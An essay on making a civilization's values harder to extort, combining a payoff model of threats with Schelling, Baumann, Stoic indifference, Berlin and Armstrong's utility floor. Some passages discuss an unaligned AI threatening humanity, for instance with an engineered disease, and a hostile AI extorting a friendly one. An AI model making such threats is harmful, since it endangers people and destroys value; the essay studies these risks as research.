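# Shaping a civilization's values to make it harder to threaten

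## How threats work, and why values affect who can be threatened

A threat is a statement by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target complies with a demand, when the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do the harm. Kidnappers who ask for a ransom make threats in this sense, and so do protection rackets. Economists and military strategists worked out much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, largely from the perspective of the threatener, who must convince others that it would carry out a threat that damages both sides. A smaller and more recent literature is written from the perspective of the target, where the targets are whole civilizations, or AI systems acting for them, that have not finished deciding what they value.

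Values matter because a threat works only on someone who minds the harm. A man who threatens to slash a painting has leverage over its owner, but not over a passer-by who thinks it ugly. A civilization that cares about many things therefore gives a rival many things to threaten, and some of the harms it dreads may be easy to bring about. Several writers have suggested ways a civilization could prepare for this. It might care less about certain harms, or limit how bad it considers them. It might add a decoy goal for threateners to target, refuse to give in, or become willing to retaliate. All of these proposals depend on an account of what a threat is and when making one benefits the threatener.

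### Threats, warnings and trades

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) drew the basic distinction between threats and warnings in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A firm that announces it will cut its price if a competitor does is giving a warning. It is reporting its own incentives, since it would match the cut even if it had announced nothing. A driver who announces that he will ram any car that fails to give way is making a threat. He has no incentive to ram anyone, before the event or after it, and he hopes that the prospect of mutual damage will make other drivers give way.

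Whether an announcement is a threat or a warning depends on what would have happened otherwise, and that baseline can be defined in more than one way. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016) asks whether the harmful act would have occurred if nobody could have made the threat. If so, the announcement can only help the target, who gets a chance to make a deal to avoid the harm. If not, the threat is "contrived", and the target would be better off if the threatener had been unable to speak. On Elhauge's reading, Schelling looks instead at the threatener's interests immediately before the announcement. The two tests disagree about a supplier that takes on so much debt that it could pay little in damages, then says it will break its contract unless it gets a higher price. By then, breaking the contract is in the supplier's interest, so the demand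 is a warning by Schelling's test. It is still a threat by Elhauge's test, because the supplier would not have taken on the debt without someone to threaten.

Elhauge's test is the better one for the cases that matter here. A rival with plenty of time could build the means of doing harm long before it makes any demand, and it would be odd if building them early turned a threat into a warning. The test also doesn't depend on moral judgements. The philosopher Robert Nozick's baseline combined predictions about what the threatener would do with judgements about what it ought to do, and Elhauge objects that Nozick never says what the moral part requires. A moral baseline would settle very little between parties who disagree fundamentally about ethics.

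Trade is harder to separate from threats. Tobias Baumann, who writes about ways the future could contain vast amounts of suffering, observes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure, since in both, the two sides prefer a deal to the worst outcome. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong points out that hagglers threaten each other constantly, because each offer implies that the speaker will otherwise walk away. But a seller who walks away leaves the buyer no worse off than before, while an extortionist who carries out a threat leaves the target worse off than if the two had never met. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make the same point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could bargain their way to a very good future. In their example, a woman who does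 not care about animals threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless a man who does care hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

People sometimes disagree about what the default is, and some of these disagreements have no clear answer. During the Cuban missile crisis, as Armstrong describes it, the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets thought it normal for a country to station missiles with its allies, as the United States had done in Turkey. In a pay dispute, the union's default is the customary wage and the management's is a solvent company. Calling something a threat also doesn't establish who is in the right. Armstrong notes that many boycotts of the civil rights movement might count as extortion on his definition. Baumann's example is laws that punish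 bystanders for failing to help in an emergency. An egoist would by default walk past, so the state is technically extorting help from him, yet nearly everyone gains from such laws. The animal case is clearer than any of these, because the woman would have no reason to mistreat animals if nobody cared about them.

### The model

In Baumann's standard example, two parties have $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. The threatener demands $1,000 and has a button that destroys all of the target's money but costs the threatener $500 to press. Here *D* is the demand ($1,000), *c* is the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat ($500), and *H* is the harm to the target ($10,000).

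If the target yields, the threatener gains *D* and the target loses *D*. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener loses *c* and the target loses *H*. Such an *executed threat* leaves both parties worse off than if no threat had been made.

Let *p* be the chance that the target yields, and suppose for now that the threatener always carries out a threat that the target has refused. The threatener then expects to gain *pD* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is positive when

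*p* > *c* / (*c* + *D*),

which with these numbers is 500/1,500, or one third. The target, once threatened, expects to lose *pD* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

| Chance that the target yields (*p*) | Threatener's expected gain | Target's expected loss once threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −$200 | $8,200 |
| 1/3 | $0 | $7,000 |
| 0.5 | $250 | $5,500 |
| 0.9 | $850 | $1,900 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

At *p* = 1/2, the target expects to lose $5,500 and the threatener expects to gain $250. The $5,250 difference is the average amount destroyed, because the threatener presses the button half the time.

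As a target becomes more stubborn, its loss rises and then drops to zero once threatening it is known to be unprofitable. A target that always yields loses $1,000. One that yields slightly more than a third of the time still attracts threats and loses nearly $7,000 on each. One that yields slightly less than a third of the time makes threats unprofitable, so a threatener that knows this leaves it alone and it loses nothing. The $8,200 in the top row is the loss to a target that yields less than a third of the time when the threatener doesn't realize this and threatens it anyway.

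Here *p* is the threatener's estimate of what the target will do. A single target may really be undecided, but more often the threatener faces someone from a population in which some give in and others do not, and it cannot tell which kind it has met. In both cases, the target's actual disposition protects it only to the extent that the threatener can see that disposition.

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses three ratios instead of a probability. The first is the threatener's possible gain divided by its possible loss, *D*/*c*, which is 2 in the example. The second is what the target loses by giving in divided by what it further loses by refusing, *D*/(*H* − *D*), which is one ninth. The third is the harm done per unit of the threatener's loss, *H*/*c*, which is 20. Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only when the first ratio is above 1, the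 second below 1 and the third above 1. In the model, the first condition means that the threatener can break even against a target that gives in less than half the time.

The last condition is more doubtful. Schelling had already remarked that the driver of a new car can threaten to smash an old one, and Branislav Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) sets out to disprove the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the other side more than it hurts the one who carries it out. Baumann also concedes that there seems to be no fundamental obstacle to a threat that hurts both sides equally. Still, the model shows why the claim is a decent rule of thumb. If pressing the button costs the threatener $10,000, so that it ruins both parties, the threat is worth making only against a target that gives in more than ten times out of eleven. Such targets may exist, but a threatener would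 want to be very sure it had found one.

### Credibility

Assuming that the threatener always presses the button after a refusal leaves out the threatener's hardest problem, which is making the threat believable. Once the target has refused, pressing the button costs the threatener $500 and gains nothing. A target who realizes this has reason to call the bluff. The military analyst Daniel Ellsberg lectured on this problem in 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes threats as inherently implausible because carrying them out is costly or even irrational.

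A threat is credible when the target believes it, either because the target can verify it or because the threatener could not back out or would be worse off if it did. A threatener usually makes a threat credible by giving up some of its own freedom. It can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent who is paid for following through. Schelling adds that it can break a large threat into small ones and carry out the first few as a lesson. Slantchev discusses machinery that retaliates automatically, and recalls Khrushchev's claim that Soviet rockets would fly by themselves if a fight broke out over Berlin. Ellsberg also lists leaving the target unsure what the rational course is, and being irrational or appearing to be.

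According to Schelling, when a threatener commits itself in this way, the more certain it is that it will follow through, the less likely it is that it will have to. But this holds only if the target knows about the commitment and has not already made an opposite one. Both parties can commit at the same time, or a message can arrive late, and then the threatener carries out the threat even though neither side wants that. After a refusal, both would like to undo the commitment, but they may fail because they disagree about how.

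A threat can work without being fully credible. The harm *H* does not appear in the formula *c*/(*c* + *D*), but it affects the threatener's calculation through *p*. If the target thinks there is a chance *q* that the threatener will follow through, refusing has an expected harm of *qH*. Considering this threat alone, giving in is better whenever *qH* is greater than *D*. With a harm of $10,000 and a demand of $1,000, any chance above one in ten is enough. If the target minded the same event ten times as much, any chance above one in a hundred would be enough. In a similar case from Elhauge, someone holds a gun to another person's head and demands a change to a contract. The victim may correctly judge that there is only a 1% chance of being shot, but will very likely still sign.

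A weaker commitment also costs the threatener less. If it can bind itself to follow through on only one refusal in five, its expected cost per refusal falls from $500 to $100, and the threat is profitable against any target that gives in more than one time in eleven. The target is still better off paying, because a one-in-five chance of losing $10,000 is worse than losing $1,000. So a target that minds a harm intensely has more to lose if the threatener acts, and is also easier to threaten for those who are unlikely to follow through.

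Baumann doubts that these difficulties would vanish between very capable agents that could read each other's intentions, or even each other's source code. The threatener could see that the target is unwilling to give in and that a threat would gain nothing, but the target could just as well see that the threatener is committed to acting and that it had better give in. Mutual transparency does not by itself favour either party, which is one reason some writers look for a rule for refusing threats that a target could adopt beforehand.

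### Where a target can intervene

A target usually cannot do anything about the button's existence, but it can try to change the numbers associated with it in four places.

The target can change how much it minds the harm. If losing the money were only as bad for the target as losing $800, paying $1,000 to prevent the loss would make no sense. The threatener would have to ask for less than $800, and a smaller demand makes the threat less attractive. With a demand of $800, the break-even point rises from 33% to about 38%, and with a demand of $100, it rises to 83%.

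The target can change how often it yields. In the example, it needs to bring *p* below one third and let potential threateners know it has done so.

It can raise the cost of inflicting the harm. If pressing the button costs $5,000, the break-even point is five sixths. Part of *c* may be social, since a threatener puts future trade with the target at risk and may alarm others. Baumann thinks these effects usually count against the threatener, though he allows for settings, such as the mafia, where carrying out threats earns respect. If everyone who watches is impressed, the threatener may lose nothing on balance by pressing the button, and the threat is then worth making against a target with any chance of yielding.

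Finally, the target can try to change what the threatener destroys when it carries out a threat. This does not change *p*, *D* or *c*. The threatener still carries out threats as often as before, but the target hopes that they destroy something of no importance.

Schelling already described altering oneself as a defence against threats. A target can change its own incentives, or misrepresent them, so that it appears it would come out ahead even if the threatener acted. He thinks genuine obstinacy or disbelief may work even better, because they are more convincing than a pretence. But the target has to display these traits before the threatener commits itself, because afterwards they only ensure that both sides lose.

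Other measures are less drastic. Baumann suggests holding wealth in forms that an extortionist cannot use, such as a doctorate. A target might also hide what it cares about, so that a threatener cannot tell which threat would hurt most. And if people come to share more of their values, the harm a threatener has in mind will more often be one that it also wants to avoid.

### A civilization that has not made up its mind

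*H* is more or less given for a person with $10,000 in the bank, but it is partly open for a civilization that has not settled its values. Such a civilization may expect to spend a long time working out what it values, with the help of information and argument. Its conclusions will determine which events count as disvalue (whatever makes an outcome worse according to a given set of values), how heavily each one counts, and therefore what a rival can threaten. If the civilization concludes that a certain kind of computer program can suffer terribly, a rival that can run such programs in bulk gains a new way to threaten it. This is *cheap disvalue*, meaning disvalue that takes the rival little to produce compared with how much the target minds it. In the model, *H*/*c* is then far above 20.

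By one argument, none of this should make much difference. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a case in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals are not the ones people wanted it to have, controls 1%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI does, and humans keep about 99% of the future. The argument, originally Jessica Taylor's, relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size has an equally good one. Christiano is concerned with flexible influence, which people can acquire now and decide how to use later, as a civilization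 needs to do if it does not yet know what it wants.

If the assumption held, people with unsettled values would be at no competitive disadvantage. They could gather resources as efficiently as anybody else and do their moral philosophy afterwards. Christiano goes through eleven ways the assumption might fail, two of which concern threats.

One is human fragility. Humans have to stay alive to work out what to do with their influence, while an AI with a fixed goal does not need any living creature for that. An engineered disease would kill people and leave data centres running. If the AI threatens to release one, the humans can make the same threat, but it would not deter the AI. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith returns to the assumption and lists "unique vulnerabilities" among its possible failures, with the same example that good values may specifically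 require protecting frail biological humans. On his account, the disadvantage comes from the content of the values, so it would remain even if engineers learned to build AI that does exactly what people want.

The other failure is what Christiano calls value-sensitive bargaining. Taylor's argument works for contests over a fixed total, where one side's loss is another's gain, but an executed threat destroys value. In the same world, divided 99% to 1%, if the party with 1% can threaten to destroy what the others have, the final division may depend on how much each side minds the destruction, and the small party may end up with much more than 1%. The humans cannot copy this strategy with equal success unless the AI has something it minds losing just as much.

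Christiano replies that a party with 99% of the resources can often stop the party with 1%. This is a good point and easy to forget when looking at payoff tables. In the button example, nobody asks why the target doesn't take the button away. Ordinary societies deal with most extortion by arresting the extortionists, without victims needing to become indifferent to their own property.

How well the reply works depends on what the minority has to do to cause the harm. To attack the majority's cities, it has to get past the majority's defences, but it can mistreat animals or run programs that suffer with only a place of its own. To stop that, the majority has to know what happens inside territory it does not control and be ready to step in. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the extreme case of vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would spread outward and destroy everything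 it reached. If somebody with few resources could trigger it, the majority would need effective policing everywhere. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably do require a good deal of constraint on certain competitors, and he finds the prospect of that much control frightening in itself.

### How much could be at stake

Moorhouse and MacAskill are generally hopeful about bargaining between people with different moral views. If one group wants a pleasant Milky Way and another wants to fill distant galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both can get nearly everything they want. Their main reservation is about threats, because they argue that much of the value of the future could be lost even if only a small share of resources were used to carry them out.

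A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which executed threats use 1% of all resources to produce the worst outcomes those resources can produce. If bad and good things weigh equally, the loss is two percentage points, one because that 1% no longer produces anything good and another because it produces something equally bad. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the 1% contributes −100 against the +99 from everything else, and the future as a whole is worse than nothing. This could also happen without bad things being intrinsically weightier, because terrible things might take far fewer resources to produce than equally good things. How vulnerable a moral view is to threats also depends on whether it sets an upper or lower limit on value. The same essay argues that threats to withhold something good are less worrying, because a threatener generally gets more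 leverage from the same resources by threatening to cause harm.

The 1% is an illustration, and the essay doesn't estimate how much would really go to carrying out threats. Schelling observed that when parties read each other correctly, threats either work or are never made, which gives some reason to hope the figure would be low. But in the table above, threatening a target that yields half the time is profitable, and half of those threats are carried out. If many groups bargain at high stakes with imperfect knowledge of one another, the result could fall anywhere between these two cases. The arithmetic does show that, on views that weigh bad things heavily, even a low figure would not be reassuring.

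Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that people who hold the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever carried out. A target in Baumann's example that always pays has a tenth of its money left after nine demands. It might have won some of that back if it had been willing to make threats of its own. The essay says only that this "may" be so and does not argue it at length, but the model helps explain why it might be. Someone who minds a harm also minds inflicting it, so *c* is higher for them than for someone indifferent. Carlsmith makes a related point about moral constraints: an AI that wants only paperclips is free to lie, cheat and steal, while agents with good values may not be.

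Moorhouse and MacAskill are not confident that a legal order forbidding threats could be both acceptable to all sides and stable. Existing law acts against blackmail and contracts signed under duress, but it has never ruled out every threat that destroys value. They take this as a sign that it may be hard to define objectively which threats to forbid. They still conclude that preventing value-destroying threats deserves serious effort, even if it requires considerable sacrifices.

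They also say that there is very little public writing on the subject, because learning about threats can sometimes make threats more likely, so those who study them are reluctant to spread their work. They think the subject is important but say they have not studied it in depth themselves. For existing discussion, they point to the preface to Jesse Clifton's research agenda on conflict and advanced AI, and to Baumann's essay on deflecting threats with a decoy goal.

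## Ceasing to care: the Stoic answer to the tyrant

The oldest proposal for making oneself hard to threaten is to stop caring about the threatened harm. The Stoics, a school of philosophy that began in Athens around 300 BCE, taught that only choosing well is good for a person and only choosing badly is bad. They called everything else indifferent, including health, property, reputation and life. Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoicism in the Roman Empire in the late first and early second centuries, applied this doctrine to threats. His pupils had practical reasons to listen, since emperors of the period banished and killed people who displeased them.

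### The exchange with the tyrant

In the opening chapter of Epictetus's *Discourses*, a powerful man demands that a philosopher tell him a secret. The philosopher refuses, because keeping it is in his power. When the man threatens to chain him, the philosopher answers that chains can hold his leg but not his will, and that prison would hold only his body. When the man threatens to behead him, the philosopher asks when he ever claimed that his own head couldn't be cut off.

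A later chapter turns this into a general rule. When a tyrant threatens him with chains, Epictetus replies that the tyrant is threatening his hands and feet, and that only someone who fears for their hands, feet, head or home has been threatened. To the objection that the fear of death compels people, he answers that they are compelled by their own opinion that complying is better than dying. In the model, the target makes the same comparison between the demand *D* and the expected harm, and Epictetus advises changing how one judges the harm. Some later proposals would put a numerical limit on how much a harm can count, and Epictetus in effect sets that limit at zero. He also thinks that people who prize their body or possessions show others how they can be caught.

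In the chapter on tyrants, the tyrant boasts that everyone pays attention to him. Epictetus replies that he pays attention to his plate too, and washes his donkey's feet. The tyrant points out that he can cut off Epictetus's head. Epictetus agrees, and says he should treat the tyrant as he would a fever, which had its own altar in Rome. The serious idea in the joke is that people can take precautions against a tyrant, as they do against a fever, without bargaining with him.

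Indifference of this kind did not always stop the harm. Epictetus admired Agrippinus, who went off to exercise while the Senate was trying him, learned he had been exiled, and set out for his first stop in time for dinner. Epictetus also quotes Thrasea, a Stoic who killed himself on Nero's orders. Both men may have kept their composure, but they were still punished. A ruler can have reasons to harm someone who doesn't mind, such as frightening onlookers who do.

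A threatener also has good reason to doubt that a professed Stoic is a real one. Epictetus complains about pupils who know all the arguments but weep when they are tested, wishing they had learned more. He compares the invincible person to an athlete who has to win again and again, against money, praise, abuse and death, in the heat and in the dark. If few people pass such tests, a tyrant may sensibly bet that a self-declared Stoic will give in.

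### Preferred indifferents

A Stoic still takes medicine and locks the door at night. Earlier Stoics had divided indifferent things into "preferred indifferents", such as health and safety, which are worth choosing when nothing more important is at stake, and those worth avoiding, such as illness and poverty. A Stoic can pursue preferred indifferents energetically without regarding their loss as an evil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)* describes the student of Stoicism as responding intelligently to his own needs and duties while wholly accepting whatever happens. In one passage of *The Golden Sayings of Epictetus*, the speaker readily says that he prefers life to death and pleasure to pain, but he refuses to perform on stage even though he will be beheaded for it.

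Whether a threatener can exploit these preferences depends on what it demands. If it demands something shameful, such as betraying a friend, the Stoic refuses, because no quantity of preferred things outweighs acting badly. If it demands money, the Stoic is only weighing some indifferent things against others, and a Stoic who would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000 has an ordinary reason to pay.

Epictetus's examples suggest that he would comply without much fuss. He agrees when told not to live in Nicopolis, Athens or Rome, and even when told to live on Gyarus, a wretched island where Rome sent criminals. He says that philosophers do not teach anyone to dispute a king's power over bodies, property or reputations. A Stoic would refuse a tyrant who ordered him to commit a crime but would give up his land on demand.

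In the model, caring less about all losses gives a target little protection. Suppose the target in the standard example learns to mind every loss one tenth as much. Losing $10,000 now feels like losing $1,000 used to, and paying $1,000 feels like paying $100. The ratio is the same, so the target still does better by paying whenever the chance that the threatener will follow through is above one in ten. The threatener also gains as much from the money as before. To become harder to threaten, a target has to care less about the harm without caring less about what the threatener wants. Stoicism achieves this when the demand concerns the target's integrity, but not when it is for resources. A civilization that hopes to do good with its resources would lose a great deal by giving them up so easily.

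Epictetus might reply that wars and tyrannies come from wanting land and other people's cloaks. A world of only Stoics would probably contain few people who make threats, but that is little help to a civilization whose rival is not Stoic.

### Berlin's objection

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* objects to this strategy in a section called "The Retreat to the Inner Citadel". Berlin imagines a ruler who cannot defend his kingdom's long frontiers, so he pulls them in until nothing vulnerable remains. Likewise, a tyrant can threaten a man's property, his freedom and the people he loves, but cannot bend him once he has killed his own natural affections. Berlin compares this to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg.

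Berlin grants that self-denial can bring serenity and strength, but he denies that it makes anyone freer. If freedom were the ability to do whatever one wishes, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want only the life he had designed for them. Someone who hides from an enemy behind locked doors may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but is he freer than if he had captured the enemy? Berlin adds that giving up desires to avoid being hurt has no natural stopping point short of death, because anything alive can be hurt.

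A civilization worried about threats could answer that its concern is safety, not liberty. Much of the objection still applies. A target can always reduce the number of threats that succeed against it by wanting less. In the extreme case, a civilization that valued nothing would be impossible to threaten, but it would also have no reason to protect itself. The number of successful threats is therefore a poor measure of how well a civilization is doing. How well it does by its original values depends on how much of what it cared about survives.

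Berlin extends the point from persons to groups. He finds some element of the same attitude in all political isolationism and economic self-sufficiency, and describes people retreating into their own sect, planned economy or insulated territory. The comparison only partly works, because a country that grows its own food so that no foreign supplier can starve it still minds hunger as much as ever. It has only made the harm harder to inflict. A sect that teaches its members to despise what outsiders could take from them is much closer to Epictetus. Self-sufficiency is no defence against a rival that can run programs that suffer inside the rival's own borders. To retreat from that threat, a civilization would have to stop finding out about the suffering or stop caring about it.

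Berlin also suggests that the doctrine spread in Greece after Macedon ended the independence of the democracies, in Rome after the Republic fell, and in the German states after the Thirty Years War. In each case people had lost the power to change their circumstances. A majority that could disarm the threatener still has that power, so it has less excuse for starting by changing what it cares about.

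### Adaptive preferences and character planning

Berlin calls the doctrine a sublime form of sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster thinks this conflates two processes, which he separates in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). A slightly different version of that paper became a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

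Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when it has adjusted to the available options through a process that goes on "behind my back". In *character planning*, a person notices that they are frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what they want. Elster gives the Stoics as an example. He thinks adaptive preferences tend to overshoot and usually involve disparaging what is out of reach, while character planning can stop at the right point and more often involves learning to value what is within reach.

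Elster tentatively proposes a test. New circumstances may make someone indifferent between options they used to rank, but they should not reverse the ranking. His example is a free man who most wants to stay free, but would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. This reversal is a sign that the camp has shaped his preferences. If he had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment while still preferring both to being a guard, Elster would have taken it as evidence of truly Stoic self-mastery.

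This gives Elster an answer to Berlin. The tyrant's conditioned subjects are not free, because somebody else shaped their wants, but a person who shapes their own wants to fit what they can get may be free. Elster admits that he cannot define what makes a want autonomous. In the preface to the 1983 book, he concedes that he was once too enthusiastic about people choosing their own characters, and calls it "hubris" to think one can be master of one's soul. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never draws the line satisfactorily, since many harmless wants, such as the desire for food, also arise unconsciously. Colburn's own criterion is that an adaptive preference has an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of, whereas preferences formed by character planning never do.

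If a civilization openly debated and then decided to care less about some harm because rivals could threaten to inflict it, that would be character planning by either account. But the decision would also change the values of people who didn't make it. If one generation raises the next to care little about a certain kind of suffering, the parents are engaged in character planning, but what happens to the children looks more like the manipulation of wants by other people, which Elster treats separately.

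A civilization that is still working out its values could also change them without deciding to. Whenever an argument implied that it should care about something a rival could easily threaten, people might look a little harder for flaws in the argument. This would feel to them like ordinary moral debate, but the result would be an adaptive preference. Openly deciding to change the values might not remove the worry either. The philosopher David Enoch argues that adaptive preferences are less autonomous when injustice has helped cause them, and pressure from an extortionist is plausibly an injustice.

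Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), defends people who drop a desire because it is unlikely to be fulfilled and makes them unhappy. The fox in the fable instead adopts the false belief that the grapes are sour. A person can stop wanting grapes while admitting that they are sweet. It would be much harder for a civilization to stop minding the suffering of certain programs while admitting that they suffer, and still mind the same suffering elsewhere. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. Selective indifference to suffering would have trouble meeting that standard. The civilization might be tempted to conclude that the programs do not suffer, but that would repeat the fox's mistake. It is a separate problem whether an attitude's usefulness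 could ever be a reason in its favour.

### When the harm falls on someone else

If Epictetus stops minding what happens to his own leg, a tyrant who chains it does him less harm, because part of what makes chains bad for a person is minding them. But his neighbour is no better off if Epictetus stops minding what happens to the neighbour's leg. A civilization that stops caring is nearly always in this second situation. Its pain is only the pain of particular people and animals, so a government that resolves to be calm about suffering is ignoring what happens to others.

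Suppose the button in the standard example harms a bystander, and that by the target's original values this is as bad as losing $10,000. If the threatener can see that the target no longer cares, it makes no threat and the bystander is safe. If it misreads the target, it makes the threat, gets nothing and presses the button, harming the bystander. A target that cared and always paid would have lost $1,000. By the original values, indifference does worse than paying if more than one threatener in ten misreads the target, assuming that paying does not attract further threats. A target that has stopped caring about bystanders will also do nothing to protect them from fire or disease.

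Epictetus applies this indifference to other people as well. He tells the tyrant to take "those who are about me" along with Epictetus's own property. When someone asks him whether it is an evil that men die and that women and children become captives, he will not agree that it is, and he likens the destruction of Troy to the destruction of storks' nests. This is at least consistent with his view that nobody suffers damage from another person's act. The victims, like the philosopher, would lose only indifferent things. But victims can take comfort in this view only if they believe it, which a frightened child or an animal cannot do.

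Epictetus still holds that a Stoic should not neglect other people. When a magistrate tells him that he was so distressed by his daughter's illness that he left home until he heard she had recovered, Epictetus objects that he deserted her. This story is the best argument for detachment toward others, since a less frightened father might have stayed and helped. Epictetus also attacks Epicurus, the founder of a rival school, for advising the wise man not to bring up children, although having no children would leave a tyrant with fewer people to threaten. He holds that rational beings cannot secure their own good without contributing to the common good. He says that Paris, who caused the Trojan War by carrying off his host's wife, was ruined when he lost his faithfulness and his respect for hospitality, not when the Greeks ravaged his city.

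These duties make a Stoic vulnerable to threats again. If a tyrant says he will kill the magistrate's daughter unless the magistrate betrays a friend, the magistrate cannot reply that the tyrant is only threatening her body. He has to work out what a good father and a good friend would do. He will give in if he decides that protecting her comes first. If he puts loyalty to his friend first, he will refuse, and the tyrant may kill her. Detachment might help him think more clearly, but he would still face the choice the tyrant set him.

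## Capping disvalue, or ignoring what a rival can produce cheaply

Epictetus proposed not minding most harms. A target could instead keep minding them but limit how much a threatener can gain by threatening them. One way is to set a floor, treating every outcome worse than some level *L* as only as bad as *L*. Another is to give a harm less weight the fewer resources a rival needs to produce it.

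### Armstrong's floor

Stuart Armstrong proposed the floor in a short post, *Change utility, reduce extortion*, where he presents it as a crude hack rather than a solution. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, mentions it as an alternative to a decoy goal and leaves the comparison to later research. Armstrong imagines a friendly AI that pursues what people really value. Its utility function (the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes) has no lower limit, so a hostile AI could threaten it with harm of any size, and might sometimes follow through.

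The designers of the friendly AI first estimate how bad things could get without anyone trying to make them bad. Incompetence, indifference and bad luck can do great damage, but beyond some point only an AI deliberately lowering utility would produce anything worse, and the designers put the floor there. The friendly AI treats everything below the floor as equally bad, so an extortionist gains no leverage by threatening to go lower and has no reason to go lower if it carries out its threat. Armstrong expects this mistake in the AI's values to have little effect on its behaviour, because outcomes below the floor should almost never come about by chance, and an AI that found itself there would still want to get back above it.

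A flat floor leaves the AI indifferent between terrible outcomes and far worse ones. Armstrong therefore offers a variant that ranks outcomes below the floor correctly against each other but makes the floor itself the lowest point on the scale, so an extortionist would aim for exactly that point. Oddly, an AI stuck at the floor would then prefer to make things slightly worse, since anything just below the floor counts as better. Armstrong replies that the AI would almost certainly not get there by accident, but an extortionist carrying out a threat would put it there on purpose.

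How much the floor protects depends on where it is set. In the standard example, the target could also lose its $10,000 to fire or theft, so a floor set by Armstrong's rule would not protect that money at all. It would only weaken threats of something worse than any natural misfortune, such as prolonged torture. A civilization could set its floor higher to weaken threats of ordinary destruction too, but its values would then misjudge harms that happen without any threatener.

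The floor also doesn't protect against threats to withhold good things. One commenter pointed out that if utility has no upper limit, an extortionist can threaten to keep the AI's utility below a certain level forever, which might matter as much as any punishment. A ceiling on utility would help, but someone replied that people would like the unlimited upside, which an AI with a ceiling would almost certainly never deliver.

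### The floor in the standard example

A target that minds losing all $10,000 only as much as losing $800 has set its floor much higher than Armstrong would. If the target still counts any money it hands over in full, a threatener that knows about the floor has to lower its demand from $1,000 to $799.

The benefit to the target is larger than this $201 discount suggests, because nothing obliged the threatener to stop at $1,000. Without a floor, it could demand almost the full $10,000, and at that price the threat pays against a target that yields just 5% of the time. If *K* is the most that any harm can count for, the threatener's break-even point is at least

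*c* / (*c* + *K*),

which is 38% when *K* is $800. It makes no difference how likely the threatener is to follow through. Halving that chance halves the threatener's expected cost, but it also halves the largest demand that the target would accept.

As with Stoic indifference, the danger is a threatener that does not know about the floor, demands $1,000 and destroys everything when the target refuses. Compared with always paying $1,000, the floor saves $201 each time a threatener knows about it and costs $9,000 each time one does not. Judged by the original values, the floor does more harm than good if more than about one threatener in 46 does not know about it.

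The floor reduces what threateners can gain, and Baumann warns that they may punish such changes to deter targets from making them. They would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about, since only that could deter it while it was still deciding whether to change. Baumann does not consider this objection decisive.

The floor is also a fixed level, so it protects less as the target grows richer. For a target with $10,000, counting ruin as an $800 loss means treating any wealth below $9,200 as if it were $9,200. If the target later has $100,000, ruin counts as a loss of $90,800. A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the same problem, saying that an extortionist could let the AI's utility climb and then threaten to take it all away. Another thought the AI would do better to hold back its growth until it was safe than to change its values.

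### What a target does at its floor

Armstrong's floor applies to the whole outcome, including whatever the target pays. In the example, paying $1,000 leaves the target with $9,000, which is below the floor and counts as a loss of $800, the same as total ruin. The target therefore prefers to refuse if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the threatener is bluffing. By its original values, it is risking another $9,000 for almost nothing.

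The same thing happens when nobody is making threats. Suppose an accident reduces the target to $5,000. It now sees no difference between $5,000 and nothing, so it has no reason to protect what is left. If someone offers it a bet with a 1% chance of restoring the full $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing everything, it accepts because it sees nothing to lose, even though by its original values it is swapping $5,000 for an expected $100.

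This recklessness begins before the target reaches the floor. With $9,300 left, it counts ruin as a loss of only $100. It would take a bet with a 20% chance of winning $700 and an 80% chance of ruin, because 0.2 × 700 is more than 0.8 × 100.

Moral views that set a lower limit on value have the same difficulty. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the essay before *Convergence and Compromise* in the same series, considers a world already close to the limit. Someone who adds up good and bad things separately might accept any amount of further suffering there in return for a little good. Someone who subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit might accept a coin flip between adding vast amounts of suffering and adding just enough good to offset the much smaller amount of suffering already there. The essay concludes that any meaningful lower limit seems implausible. Such a limit would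 also help a rival that makes no threats but wants to run programs that suffer for its own purposes, because it could get the civilization's consent by offering a small gift.

### Giving less weight to cheap harms

A floor treats a harm that costs a rival $500 to inflict the same as one that costs $5, although the $5 harm makes a much better threat. If the floor still caps the disvalue of any harm at $800, a rival that spends $5 on each threat it carries out breaks even against a target that gives in only 0.6% of the time.

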